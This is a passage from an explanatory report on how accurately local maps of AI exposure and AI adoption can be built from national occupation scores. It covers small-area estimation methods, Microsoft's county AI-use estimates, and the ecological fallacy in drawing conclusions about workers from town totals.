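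|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic | 0.30 standard deviations more | 16% |
| Nonroutine interactive | 0.24 standard deviations more | 26% |
| Routine manual | 0.18 standard deviations less | 53% |
| Software requirements | 0.15 more mentions per ad (0.09 in the smallest) | 12% |

The occupational mix therefore explains 84% of the gap in analytic work, which is good news for exposure maps, because the mix is the only thing they measure locally. If the same were true of exposure, the 5-point gap between highly urban and rural counties on the first Brookings map would be 84% of a true gap of about 6 points, and few decisions would depend on the difference.

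For routine manual work, however, about half of the gap between big cities and small towns lies within occupations, so a map of robot exposure based on national scores could miss much of it.

A national score can also exaggerate a gap. Atalay and colleagues compared job ads in the largest quarter of markets with those in the smallest. Ads in the largest markets used slightly more words for routine cognitive work, such as bookkeeping (0.76 per 1,000 against 0.71), but fewer within the same occupation. The occupational mix alone would have produced a gap 71% wider than the real one. For the other kinds of work in the table, the results were similar to those of the first comparison, with differences within occupations accounting for 14% of the analytic gap, 22% of the interactive gap and 43% of the routine manual gap. The within-occupation share for software rose from 12% to 21%.

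Analytic and interactive work is more common in larger markets, but mainly in jobs that require a college degree and hardly at all in jobs that require only a high school diploma. So a national score is probably less accurate for professionals in a small town than for cashiers there, at least for exposure to language models.

### How far to trust the ads

Like Hiring Lab's postings, these ads describe vacancies, so they overrepresent occupations with high turnover. Their industry mix is close to that of the federal survey of job openings, although health care, government, hotels and restaurants are underrepresented. When Atalay and colleagues averaged the ads by occupation, tasks varied with market size much as they do in O*NET.

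To check for random noise, Atalay and colleagues randomly reassigned ads to markets of different sizes while keeping each group's occupational mix. The part of the gap within occupations fell to nearly zero, as it should. But this test would not detect a real difference in writing style, and large employers in big cities may write more elaborate ads for the same work. One of the phrases most typical of small markets, even within the same occupation, is "skating carhop", which looks like the standard text of one drive-in restaurant chain.

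Wage data are some evidence that the differences are more than wording. Workers in the largest markets earn nearly a third more than workers in the same occupation in the smallest markets. Differences in interactive tasks, software and specialization account for about a fifth of that gap, though Atalay and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect.

The data also end more than five years before ChatGPT's release. The pattern was almost identical in 2012–2014 and 2015–2017, so it doesn't seem to change quickly. But the ads can't show whether employers in big cities have since reorganized office work around AI faster than those in small towns.

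The percentages in the table describe only differences associated with market size. Clerks in two towns of 20,000 people could do entirely different work, and this would not count toward the 16% because the towns are the same size. The figures are therefore good evidence for comparing a city with a small town, but they provide very little evidence for comparing two small towns.

### Specialists and generalists

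Atalay and colleagues also measured how much jobs within an occupation differ by listing the tasks each job ad mentions and calculating how much the lists overlap. In larger markets, there is less overlap between jobs in the same occupation, jobs in the same firm, and firms in the same industry. The pattern is stronger in industries that mostly serve local customers than in farming, mining and manufacturing. It is weaker in national chains, whose branches are organized in much the same way everywhere.

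Differences in how places divide tasks among workers affect the published share of exposed jobs, even where the average exposure score is right. Suppose that AI could speed up 80% of the work of a clerk who only processes forms and 10% of the work of a clerk who only deals with visitors. A city office employs one of each. A small-town office has two clerks who each split their day evenly between the two jobs, so each scores 45%, which is also the average in the city office. If jobs count as exposed when they score at least 50%, half of the city's clerks are exposed and none of the town's are.

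### What British workers say about their own jobs

Henseke and colleagues' index can differ between two people in the same occupation because it weights activities by how important each worker says they are. The weights come from the Skills and Employment Surveys, which interview a representative sample of workers in Britain about every five years, and they run from 1 (essential) to 0 (not at all important). The score of worker $i$ in occupational group $o$ is

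$$E_i = \frac{\sum_k P_{ok}\, I_{ik}}{\sum_k I_{ik}}$$

where $I_{ik}$ is the importance the worker gives to activity $k$ and $P_{ok}$ is an AI model's rating of how exposed that activity is in the worker's group.

Suppose that, for clerks, writing short documents is rated 0.6 and dealing with people is rated 0.1. A clerk who finds writing essential (1) and dealing with people fairly important (0.5) scores (0.6 + 0.05) / 1.5 = 0.43. A colleague with the opposite priorities scores (0.3 + 0.1) / 1.5 = 0.27, although both would have the same O*NET score.

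Occupation accounts for most of the variation in exposure between workers. Henseke and colleagues found that a set of existing occupation-level scores explained about 82% of this variation in the first version of the index, which used one AI rater instead of the current nine. Those scores are the same for everyone in an occupation, so at most about 18% of the variation can lie within occupations. The index had a standard deviation of 0.11, so a worker's score typically differs from the occupation's average by no more than about 0.05.

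Other results in Henseke and colleagues' study support the use of occupational averages. Graduates' jobs scored about 10 percentage points higher than those of people who left education with school qualifications taken at 16. But comparing workers within the same occupation removed at least 85% of this gap and of the smaller gaps by sex, age and ethnicity. The average score of others in a worker's occupation predicted whether that worker used AI at work almost as well as the worker's own score did. Exposure in Britain rose between 2017 and 2023–24 almost entirely because employment shifted toward exposed occupations, not because tasks changed within them.

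The index probably understates the variation within occupations, however. All clerks get the same rating for writing short documents, whether they write form letters or answer unusual complaints, and only the weight on that activity can differ. The survey's 44 activities cover only about a third of working hours, and 29% for administrative and secretarial staff. They are so general that a clerk who starts using AI to draft every letter might still rate writing as essential. But two people with identical jobs may use the rating scale differently, which would exaggerate the variation.

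An index of AI exposure in the UK Civil Service points to much larger differences. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) scored each role's exposure from the tasks in its job posting and found that 61% of the variation was between roles with the same department, profession and grade.

The two British results are compatible. The national survey covers occupations as different as packing and programming, so differences within occupations look small by comparison. The Civil Service has few packers and its occupations are more alike, so differences within them make up a larger share of the total. Likewise, the more similar two towns' job mixes are, the more any difference in their true exposure must come from differences within occupations, which national scores can't measure.

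Industry also makes some difference. Henseke and colleagues applied their British ranking of broad occupations and industries to 84,560 workers in 22 countries. They had scored these workers' own exposure from an OECD survey with different questions. The ranking accounted for 51% of the variation in exposure that remained after they allowed for country, sex, age, education, and literacy and numeracy, compared with 43% for a ranking by occupation alone. Some of the gain may arise only because industry helps to identify people's detailed occupations within such broad groups. Separate averages for every combination of occupation and industry still left about 30% unexplained.

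The British ranking therefore holds fairly well across countries. But these comparisons do not measure whether clerks' tasks differ between British towns, and a survey of about 5,800 workers is far too small to do so.

### The error in a town's average

If $x_{ro}$ is the true score of occupation $o$ in place $r$ and $x_o$ is the national score, the error in the local exposure average is

$$E_r^{\text{true}} - E_r = \sum_o s_{ro}\,(x_{ro} - x_o)$$

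The error in the published figure can be calculated by multiplying each occupation's local share of jobs by the gap between its local and national scores (local minus national), then adding up the results. A positive total means the published figure is too low.

Whether the gaps cancel depends on where they come from. Split each one into two parts, $x_{ro} - x_o = c_r + u_{ro}$, where $c_r$ is a shift shared by every occupation in the place and $u_{ro}$ is peculiar to one occupation there. Since the shares add up to 1, the error becomes

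$$c_r + \sum_o s_{ro}\,u_{ro}$$

The second part shrinks as the number of occupations grows, as long as the separate gaps are unrelated to one another. With 100 occupations of equal size and a typical gap of 0.05, it comes to about 0.05 / √100 = 0.005. Counting more occupations does not reduce the error from the shared shift $c_r$, which could arise, for example, if small-town employers expect everyone to spend more time with customers.

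If each national score is an accurate average of the local ones, the errors cancel for the country as a whole. They can still be large in small places, because big places dominate the average. Suppose 90% of an occupation's workers are in large cities and have a true score of 0.5, while the other 10% are in small towns and have a true score of 0.3. The national score is then 0.48, which is 0.02 too low for the cities and 0.18 too high for the towns.

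Now suppose Town A's clerks do more face-to-face work than the average American clerk, and their true score under method 1 is 0.4 instead of 0.6. Clerks hold 30% of the town's jobs, so its average falls by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, from 0.28 to 0.22. Town B, at 0.225, is then more exposed than Town A.

The method that Atalay and colleagues used to compare large and small markets shows where the lead went:

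$$E_A - E_B = \sum_o (s_{Ao} - s_{Bo})\,\bar{x}_o + \sum_o \bar{s}_o\,(x_{Ao} - x_{Bo})$$

The bars mark averages of the two towns. The first sum measures the difference in job mix, which puts Town A ahead by 0.035. The second measures the difference in what people in the same occupation do, which subtracts 0.04 and leaves Town A behind by 0.005. A published comparison leaves out the second sum because it treats $x_{Ao}$ and $x_{Bo}$ as equal.

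A gap of 0.2 for a whole town's clerks is large compared with the British figure of about 0.05 for a single worker, and averaging over many clerks should normally make the gap even smaller than that. But a modest shift shared by all occupations would have the same effect. If every occupation scored 0.03 below its national figure in Town A and 0.03 above it in Town B, Town A would again trail by 0.005.

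Market size alone probably doesn't produce shifts that big. Within the same occupation, job ads in the largest markets score only 0.05 standard deviations higher on analytic work than ads in the smallest. If exposure also differed by 0.05 standard deviations, the gap on the British index would be about 0.006, roughly a tenth of the 0.06 needed to reverse the towns' order. The true gap is probably somewhat larger, because noise in the ads inflates the standard deviation.

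A single employer could easily produce the larger gap. If most of Town A's clerks work at one insurance office, their exposure score depends on whether that office processes claims forms or serves customers in person.

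## What can small-area estimation repair?

A survey of 50 workers in each town is too small to show which town is more exposed, and no survey records how the clerks in either town spend their day. Statisticians usually deal with small samples by using small-area estimation, which combines the few survey responses from a place with data from elsewhere. This could make estimates of a small town's job mix much less noisy. It can do very little about the lack of task data, because there are no local responses about tasks to combine.

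The name "small-area estimation" is slightly misleading. Pfeffermann (2013), in *New Important Developments in Small Area Estimation*, points out that the problem is a small sample, not a small area, and that an "area" can also be an industry or a group of people. A county of a million people counts as a small area if a survey reached only 20 of them.

Agencies set different standards for precision. Kaputa's *Small Area Estimation for the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* describes a Census Bureau business survey that aims for a standard error of 15% of the estimate in its figures for industries within states. Under method 1, both 50-worker surveys would meet that target, with standard errors of about 11%, but they still would not establish how the towns rank.

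### Direct, synthetic and composite estimates

A direct estimate uses only data from the area itself. It is right on average, but with few answers any single survey can land far from the truth. A synthetic estimate applies a relation from a larger population to the characteristics of the place:

$$\hat\theta_r^{\text{syn}} = \sum_k z_{rk}\,\hat B_k$$

Here $z_{rk}$ is the value of characteristic $k$ in place $r$, and $\hat B_k$ is the effect of that characteristic, estimated from all places together. If the characteristics are each occupation's share of local jobs and the effects are the national scores, the formula gives the local exposure average. So every exposure map that multiplies national scores by local job shares is a synthetic estimate, even if the local job counts are exact.

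Synthetic estimates are stable because they use a relation estimated from a large sample, but they can be badly biased. Pfeffermann's formula for the bias amounts to the error in a town's average described in the previous section, which adds up the gaps between local and national scores. According to *Small Area Estimation of Health Outcomes* (2020), synthetic estimates are unpopular because they may be heavily biased. They are nevertheless the standard method for estimating exposure, and the published figures include no estimate of the bias.

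Measuring the bias would take a local survey of tasks, and even that might not be enough. Suppose a small survey of what Town A's workers do gives an average exposure of 0.22, with a sampling variance of 0.00103, while the published figure is 0.28. The squared difference is 0.0036. Sampling error alone would produce a squared difference of about 0.00103, so the estimate of the squared bias is 0.0036 − 0.00103 = 0.00257, a bias of about 0.05. But if the same survey had given 0.26, the estimate would be 0.0004 − 0.00103 = −0.00063, and a squared bias cannot be negative. *Design-based composite estimation of small proportions in small domains* (2022) warns that estimates of this kind are very unstable for single small areas. Pfeffermann says that it is usually impossible to assess the bias accurately enough for a given area.

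A composite estimate is a weighted average of a direct and a synthetic estimate. It is less noisy than the direct estimate but takes on some of the synthetic estimate's bias. The ideal weight is hard to choose because it depends on that bias, which nobody can measure, so statisticians often give local data more weight as the local sample grows.

### The Fay–Herriot model

Robert Fay and Roger Herriot found a less arbitrary rule in 1979, when they were estimating incomes in places with fewer than 1,000 people. Their model has two equations. The sampling equation describes the survey:

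$$d_r = \theta_r + e_r, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(e_r) = \psi_r$$

Here $d_r$ is the direct estimate for place $r$, $\theta_r$ is the true value, and $e_r$ is the sampling error, with variance $\psi_r$. The linking equation describes how places differ from one another:

$$\theta_r = m_r + v_r, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(v_r) = \sigma_v^2$$

The prediction $m_r$ comes from a regression on characteristics known for every place, such as its industries or share of graduates. The term $v_r$ is whatever sets the place apart from others with the same prediction. Its variance $\sigma_v^2$, the between-area variance, is the same for all places.

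The weight on local data compares the two variances, and the final estimate is a composite:

$$\gamma_r = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \psi_r}, \qquad \hat\theta_r = \gamma_r\,d_r + (1-\gamma_r)\,m_r$$

The combined estimate stays close to the local data when the survey is precise, meaning $\psi_r$ is small, and moves toward the prediction when the survey is thin. This movement is called shrinkage. A place with no respondents gets the prediction alone. When the regression and the between-area variance are known, the combined estimate's mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) is $\gamma_r\psi_r$, which is always smaller than the direct estimate's $\psi_r$.

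Town A's direct estimate from 50 workers is 0.28, with a sampling variance of 0.00103. Suppose a regression across many towns predicts 0.24 for a town with the same industries, and the between-area variance is 0.0005. The weight on local data is then 0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.00103) = 0.33. The composite estimate is 0.33 × 0.28 + 0.67 × 0.24 = 0.253. Its standard error is √(0.33 × 0.00103) ≈ 0.018, compared with 0.032 for the survey alone.

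With larger samples the prediction soon matters less. The table keeps the direct estimate at 0.28 and changes only the number of workers surveyed.

| Workers surveyed in Town A | Standard error, direct | Weight on local data | Composite estimate | Standard error, composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.072 | 0.09 | 0.244 | 0.021 |
| 50 | 0.032 | 0.33 | 0.253 | 0.018 |
| 220 | 0.015 | 0.68 | 0.267 | 0.013 |
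| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.91 | 0.276 | 0.007 |

Better estimates don't necessarily give a clearer ranking. If the regression also predicts 0.24 for Town B, shrinkage raises that town's figure from 0.225 to 0.233. The gap between the towns falls from 0.055 to 0.020, with a standard error of 0.025, and the probability that Town A is more exposed falls from 91% to 79%. The lower figure is probably more realistic. With a between-area variance of 0.0005, two towns with the same prediction typically differ by about 0.03, so much of the 0.055 gap between two samples of 50 workers is likely to be noise.

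The standard error of 0.018 is a little too small because it leaves out the uncertainty from estimating the regression and the between-area variance. Pfeffermann reviews several ways to allow for this, most of which repeat the whole estimation on altered or simulated data. The correction matters most when the model covers few places.

The more serious limitation is that 0.253 estimates the average exposure that a full count of Town A's jobs would give, with every clerk still scored at 0.6. The direct estimate uses local data on which jobs people hold, but it remains synthetic about what they do in them.

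### Models of individual workers

The Fay–Herriot model needs one figure per place. A unit-level model uses each person's answer:

$$y_{ir} = z_{ir}'\beta + v_r + \varepsilon_{ir}$$

Here $y_{ir}$ is the score of worker $i$ in place $r$, $z_{ir}'\beta$ is a prediction from characteristics such as education and industry, $v_r$ is again the part specific to the place, and $\varepsilon_{ir}$ is the part specific to the worker. Statisticians used this model in 1988 to estimate the area under corn and soybeans in Iowa counties from farmers' reports and satellite images.

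Small-area estimates of exposure could start from a survey of tasks like the one Henseke and colleagues used for Britain, provided it recorded where people work. Scores on their index have a standard deviation of 0.11. If towns differed as much as in the Town A example, data from ten respondents in a town would get a weight of 0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.11² / 10) = 0.29. That weight is low, but this is the only approach described here that could detect a town whose clerks do unusual work. Researchers would also need the town's averages for every characteristic in the regression.

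For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person uses AI at work, the usual method is multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP), which pollsters use to forecast elections in single constituencies. The regression estimates the rate for each type of person in each place. Poststratification then weights the types by their actual numbers in the place:

$$\hat p_r = \sum_c \frac{N_{rc}}{N_r}\,\hat p_{rc}$$

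Here $\hat p_{rc}$ is the estimated rate for people of type $c$ in place $r$, $N_{rc}$ is the number of them there, and $N_r$ is the total number of people there. If 60% of graduates and 30% of other workers use AI nationally, and graduates make up 20% of Town A's workers, the estimate for Town A is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36%.

So far this is another synthetic estimate, but the multilevel part adds an effect for the place. If a few dozen respondents in Town A used AI less than similar people elsewhere, the model would lower both rates there, though by less than the full difference. If it lowered each by 4 points, the town's estimate would be 32%. For an official who wants to know about adoption, a national survey analyzed with this method may well be more useful than another exposure map.

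### Poverty, unemployment and payrolls

The US government already uses shrinkage estimates of poverty to help allocate federal funds. The Census Bureau's *2010–2024 County-Level Estimation Details* describes how the bureau produces them each year for 3,141 counties and similar areas. A regression predicts the number of poor people in each county from tax returns, food benefit records, population and the 2000 census. The bureau combines this prediction with the county's own result from the American Community Survey, using the weights of the Fay–Herriot model, and gives every county a 90% confidence interval. It found that uncertainty about the weights added a negligible amount to the error in the estimates because there are so many counties.

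The bureau then scales the county estimates in each state so that they add up to a separate state estimate. Pfeffermann recommends this step, called benchmarking, as protection against a bad model, because the state figure doesn't depend on the county regression. But simple scaling changes every county in a state by the same percentage, however good its own data are. *Fully Bayesian Benchmarking for Small Area Models with Count Data* (2026) instead includes the state totals in a model of child poverty, with Maryland's counties as the example.

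Statistics Canada uses small-area estimation to estimate monthly employment and unemployment for small cities and rural areas. *Small Area Estimation Methodology Using Labour Force Survey Data* (2024) describes the method. The main predictor is the number of people who receive employment insurance. Because estimates of sampling variance are unreliable in small samples, the agency smooths them with a second model. It also tested for areas that don't fit the main model and found no obvious ones.

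Statistics Canada compared small-area and direct estimates for May 2016 with that year's census. On average, the small-area estimates were considerably closer to the census. *Mapping Subnational Vulnerability to Inadequate Micronutrient Intake* (2026) tested small-area models on nutrition data. The models consistently had smaller errors than direct estimates, and their intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

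The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Implementation of new small area model* announced a more flexible version of the Fay–Herriot model for state and metro payroll figures based on small samples. The bureau has used this version since March 2022. The new model no longer treats the sampling variances as known.

All of these programs have predictors close to what they estimate. People on food benefits are mostly poor, and people on employment insurance are mostly out of work. For a town's job mix, the counterpart would be its industries, which insurance records cover almost completely, so a regression could plausibly do well. But the official occupation figures for a town already contain a lot of staffing data that the bureau borrows from similar employers elsewhere to fill gaps. Treating those figures as direct estimates and shrinking them again would use some of the outside information twice.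 There is no predictor of this quality for a town's tasks.

### Microsoft's county estimates of AI use

The most ambitious small-area estimates about AI measure adoption instead of exposure. On May 27, 2026, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab published estimates, for every US county, of the share of working-age people who actively use AI, along with a technical paper, *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had introduced the measure to compare countries.

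The data are anonymized records, mostly from desktop and laptop computers, of people using ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and other services. The lab counts only users with at least 90 minutes of activity in a month and assigns them to counties by internet address, which is unreliable near county borders. In many counties the raw figures are too noisy to publish. The model for county $r$ is

$$y_r \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(\mu_r\kappa_r,\ (1-\mu_r)\kappa_r\big)$$

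$$\log\frac{\mu_r}{1-\mu_r} = \alpha + z_r'\beta + s_{\text{state}(r)} + u_r + \varepsilon_r$$

The first line is the sampling equation. The observed share $y_r$ scatters around the true share $\mu_r$. Counties with more users have a higher $\kappa_r$, which narrows the scatter. The Beta distribution keeps shares between 0 and 1.

The second line, the linking equation, contains a national baseline $\alpha$, an effect for the county's age groups and for how urban it is ($z_r'\beta$), an effect for its state, a spatial effect $u_r$ and a leftover $\varepsilon_r$. The spatial effect lets data from neighboring counties inform a county's estimate. In models of this type, each area's effect is drawn from a normal distribution centered on the average effect of the areas next to it (Paige, Fuglstad and colleagues, 2019, *Design- and Model-Based Approaches to Small-Area Estimation*).

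New York County's estimate closely follows its own records. Harding County, New Mexico, has 635 people, and its estimate comes almost entirely from its neighbors, age structure and rural classification. That makes it close to a pure synthetic estimate, but on a map it looks like any other county's.

Misra and colleagues replaced the estimates for 268 of the 3,143 counties (8.5%), most of them small, with simpler ones based on age and state, because unreliable locations or unusually high user counts had distorted the originals. They then adjusted for local access to computers, phones and broadband, and scaled all the estimates to match the lab's national figure of about 31%.

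Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* puts AI usage at 32.9% in metropolitan counties and 16.2% in rural ones. College towns have the highest rates. Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026) lists Williamsburg, Virginia, home of the College of William and Mary, first at 73.2%. *America's new AI map shows something surprising* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contrasts this result with the places technologists usually picture, such as San Francisco, Seattle, New York and Boston.

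The rural and college-town patterns are real in counties with plenty of data, as far as Microsoft's records show. In the smallest counties they are partly assumed, because the model uses age and urban classification to fill in missing data. Counting those counties as further evidence for the patterns would be circular.

Misra and colleagues ran two tests. In the first they left out one state at a time, 51 times in all, and predicted its counties from national relationships alone. These predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the full model's estimates, and the average difference was 2.0 percentage points. That is a good result for a model with so few predictors, but it is easy to overrate:

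- The comparison is with the model's own estimates, not with an outside measure of AI use.
- It covers only 1,602 counties, each with more than 10,000 users, so it leaves out the small counties that depend most on the model.
- Both sets of figures went through the same adjustments for computers and broadband, which probably raised the correlation.

The second test examined the spatial effect, which borrows information from neighboring counties. In each of the five most populous states, the lab hid a block of adjoining counties, about a fifth of the total, and predicted them with and without the spatial effect. Borrowing reduced the typical error by 10% to 18% in California, Florida and Pennsylvania, but in Texas and New York the model did as well or slightly better without it. The assumption that neighboring counties are alike is therefore useful but can fail, as it probably would for a college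 town surrounded by farms.

Nobody has independent county data on AI use to check these estimates against. Misra and colleagues point out that the age pattern matches national surveys by Pew and Gallup, which is some reassurance. Their support for the gap between cities and rural areas is weaker, because they cite only a survey of how much people trust AI and know about it. They also say that their tests can't rule out a bias shared by all counties. People with Microsoft software may differ from everyone else, and smoothing between counties wouldn't reveal that.

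### Wrong scores, missing predictors and unusual towns

A wrong exposure score is the clearest example of an error that shrinkage doesn't correct. The same 50 workers in Town A give a direct estimate of 0.28 under method 1 and 0.24 under method 2. If method 1 overstates clerical exposure, the error affects Town A's direct estimate, the other towns' estimates used in the regression, and the state average used for benchmarking, so comparing these figures with each other can't reveal it. The standard error of 0.018 doesn't include this error either, although the two methods differ by 0.04 for Town A.

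A model also can't correct for factors it leaves out. Pfeffermann stresses that when a sample is very small, even the most elaborate model is of little use without good predictors. Microsoft's model has no information on industries or occupations, but in a separate analysis Misra and colleagues found that AI use is higher in counties with more professional, information, finance and health care jobs, even after allowing for age, income and urban classification. A small rural county with a large insurance office would therefore get much the same prediction as a ranching county with the same age structure in the same state. Adding industry shares would be an obvious improvement.

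Finding good predictors is slow. Kaputa reports testing 15 regressions for each outcome in each of about ten industries. A predictor can also be noisy if it comes from another small survey. Suppose the model for Town A uses the town's share of graduates, which has a standard error of 0.05, and each extra percentage point raises predicted exposure by 0.3 points. The formula in Pfeffermann's review adds (0.67 × 0.3 × 0.05)² to the mean squared error, which raises the estimate's standard error from 0.018 to about 0.021.

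Shrinkage can also hide much of what makes a town unusual. The mean squared error is an average over all the places the model covers, and Pfeffermann notes that the estimate for any given place is biased. Suppose a big claims-processing office gives a town a true average of 0.34, and its survey is as noisy as Town A's. The regression still predicts 0.24. After shrinkage, the expected estimate is 0.24 + 0.33 × 0.10 = 0.273, which removes two-thirds of the town's difference from the prediction. With these variances, the direct estimate is better for any town whose true average is more than 0.045 from its prediction. That would be about 4% of towns if the differences follow a bell curve, and these towns have the most reason to want their own figure.

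Unusual towns can also distort the estimates for ordinary ones. *A two-component normal mixture alternative to the Fay-Herriot model* (2015) explains that a few outliers can inflate the between-area variance until the model hardly shrinks anything. If 3 towns out of 100 were 0.2 away from their predictions, the variance would rise from 0.0005 to about 0.0017, and the weight on Town A's noisy survey would rise from 0.33 to 0.62. The paper's mixture model lets a small proportion of areas have a larger variance than the rest. An official who knows about the claims office could more simply ask the employer how many people work there and what they do.

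### An interval for a town's exposure

Shrinkage deals with one source of error, and a published figure should allow for the others too. Simulation is the easiest way to do that, and a spreadsheet is enough for two towns:

1. Choose two or more sets of scores that are meant to measure the same thing. A usage-based measure doesn't belong with scores of what AI could do, and a score that includes robots doesn't belong with one that covers only language models.
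2. Draw a plausible set of job shares for each place, given the size of its survey. For Town A that means drawing 50 workers at random from a town that is 30% clerical, 10% professional and 60% manual. If the survey reached only a few employers, use a smaller number. If there is a good small-area model of the job mix, draw from its results instead.
3. Pick one set of scores at random and use it for every place. Using different scores for different towns would treat an error in the clerical score as if it could occur in one town and not in the other.
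4. Add a random error to each place for local differences in tasks. Its size is a judgment, because nobody has measured it.
5. Repeat this a few thousand times. For each place, report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results and how often it takes each rank.

With equal chances for methods 1 and 2, surveys of 50 workers and, for now, no error for local tasks, the results are roughly these:

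| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual single figure, method 1 | 0.28 | 0.225 |
| 95% interval, method 1 only | 0.22 to 0.34 | 0.18 to 0.27 |
| 95% interval, both methods | 0.20 to 0.33 | 0.18 to 0.31 |
| Chance of being more exposed, method 1 only | 91% | 9% |
| Chance of being more exposed, method 2 only | 35% | 65% |
| Chance of being more exposed, both methods | 63% | 37% |

A 63% chance is weak support for ranking Town A first, and a bigger survey wouldn't help. With a perfect count of jobs in both towns, the chance would be exactly 50%, because Town A leads under method 1 and trails under method 2. The only way to learn more is to find out which method is better. Adding an error for local tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each town, only lowers the chance from 63% to 62%. This error would matter more for two large cities with precise job counts and scores that agree across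 methods.

The 63% also assumes that both methods are equally likely to be right. Someone who thought method 1 was four times as likely to be right as method 2 would get 80%. That's a reason to publish each method's results next to the combined one, so that readers can apply their own weights.

For a long list of places, such as Hiring Lab's 386 metros, the useful output is a range of ranks for each one.

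The second step is the hardest for outsiders because the official tables don't show how the errors in different occupations are related. The Bureau of Labor Statistics could do it easily. It already recalculates its occupation estimates on 300 resamples of its data, so it could calculate each area's average exposure for each resample and publish the spread.

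## What do differences between areas say about the workers in them?

Suppose we knew exactly how exposed each town was and how many jobs it lost last year, and the more exposed towns had lost more. The lost jobs could still all have belonged to less exposed workers, such as cooks and drivers. Concluding from the town figures that exposed workers lost their jobs would be an ecological inference, a conclusion about individuals drawn from totals or averages for areas, which can be wrong even when every figure is exact.

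### Immigrants and illiteracy in 1930

The standard example is Robinson's 1950 paper, *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which compared birthplace with illiteracy in the 1930 US census. Among people aged ten or over, 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, against 3.1% of the native-born. Across individuals, foreign birth and illiteracy had a weak positive correlation of 0.118.

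Robinson then compared the percentage of people in each place who were foreign-born with the percentage who were illiterate. The correlation was −0.526 across states and −0.619 across the nine large regions that the census calls divisions. A reader with only the state figures would have concluded that immigrants were more literate than other Americans.

Both results are correct. Immigrants had mostly settled outside the South, in states where native-born residents were more likely to be literate. A state's totals show how many residents were foreign-born and how many were illiterate, but not how many were both. Researchers use the term "ecological fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that a relation among places also holds among people.

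Area data can also show the correct direction of a relationship but badly misstate its strength. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 for individuals, 0.773 for states and 0.946 for divisions. About five in six Black Americans were literate, even though race seems to explain illiteracy almost completely on a plot of the nine divisions.

The reverse error, sometimes called the atomistic fallacy, is to assume that a relation among people also holds among places. If Robinson's national rates had applied in every state, a state where 25% of people were foreign-born would have had 4.8% illiteracy, and one where 1% were would have had 3.2%. But states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. Researchers who later reanalyzed the same census found that the states' mix of race and birthplace could not account for the large differences in illiteracy between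 them.

Every local figure built from national scores risks the reverse error of assuming that what holds for workers also holds for areas. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell nationally, relative to other jobs. But towns with more workers in exposed occupations haven't necessarily lost more jobs for young people. A town's insurers might win customers from elsewhere by using AI, or the young people they no longer hire might find work at the local hospital.

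### What two totals can establish

Under method 1, with the lower cutoff of 0.3, 40% of Town A's workers are in exposed jobs. Suppose that 6% of all the town's workers lost their jobs last year. The two totals are connected by an equation that is true by definition:

$$T = X\,b_e + (1-X)\,b_u$$

Here $T$ is the share of all workers who lost their jobs, $X$ is the share in exposed jobs, $b_e$ is the loss rate among exposed workers and $b_u$ is the loss rate among everyone else. One equation can't determine two unknown rates, but it does limit them. Duncan and Davis pointed out in 1953 that the rate for the exposed group must satisfy

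$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{T-(1-X)}{X}\right) \le b_e \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{T}{X}\right)$$

Of every 100 workers in Town A, 40 are exposed and 6 lost their jobs. If all 6 were exposed, the loss rate among the exposed is 6/40, or 15%. If none were, it is 0%. By the same reasoning, the rate for the other 60 workers is between 0% and 10%.

The two rates also constrain each other. If 12% of exposed workers lost their jobs, 2% of the rest did. If only 3% of exposed workers lost their jobs, 8% of the rest did, and exposed jobs were safer.

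These bounds assume that the two totals are right and cover the same people, but nothing about how workers or employers behave. They also depend on who counts as exposed. With a cutoff of 0.5, only the clerical 30% count, and the upper limit rises to 20%. Cho and Manski (2009), in *Cross-Level/Ecological Inference*, treat the bounds as a case of partial identification, the approach that Ogut and Yin applied to exposure scores.

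Data for smaller areas can narrow the range of possible answers. *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (King, 1997) estimates what share of Hispanics voted in a Philadelphia senate district in 1990. A cruder calculation that earlier researchers used allowed anything from 0% to 100%. Calculating bounds for each of 250 precincts and combining them narrowed the range to 0.1% to 43.7%.

Local data help less with job losses. A local area narrows the combined range only if its loss rate exceeds its share of either exposed or unexposed workers. A mining town where 2% of workers are exposed and 6% lost their jobs would narrow it, because at least two-thirds of the losses must have been among unexposed workers. Few towns are like that, so adding county data would barely narrow a state's range.

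Narrower bounds require assumptions. *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* lets a group's rate rise or fall in a straight line with the group's share of the local population. In tests on 8,430 data sets with known answers, its bounds were about 44% narrower than Duncan and Davis's. The same reduction in Town A would still leave a range more than 8 percentage points wide.

### Goodman's regression

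In 1953, Leo Goodman proposed a way to estimate a single job-loss rate for exposed workers and a single rate for unexposed workers from town totals. If each group's rate is the same in every town, the towns' overall loss rates fall on a straight line when plotted against their exposed shares. The line's height at an exposed share of zero is the rate for unexposed workers, and its height at 100% is the rate for exposed workers.

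Suppose 9% of exposed workers and 4% of other workers lose their jobs in every town. A town with 20% of its workers exposed loses 0.2 × 9% + 0.8 × 4% = 5% of its jobs, and a town with 40% exposed loses 6%. The line through those two points gives 4% at zero exposure and 9% at full exposure, so the regression recovers both rates.

Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, show that the method still works on average when rates differ between places, if those differences are unrelated to each place's size and mix of groups. They compare this condition to a randomized experiment. For exposure, it would be like spreading office jobs across the country by lottery. But office jobs cluster in big cities with many graduates, and those cities differ from small towns in many other ways that affect employment.

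Goodman advised against using the regression when its assumptions fail. King observes that later researchers often used it anyway, and that it became the most common method for expert witnesses in US voting rights cases, who need to use precinct totals to estimate how racial groups voted.

### A regression that fails

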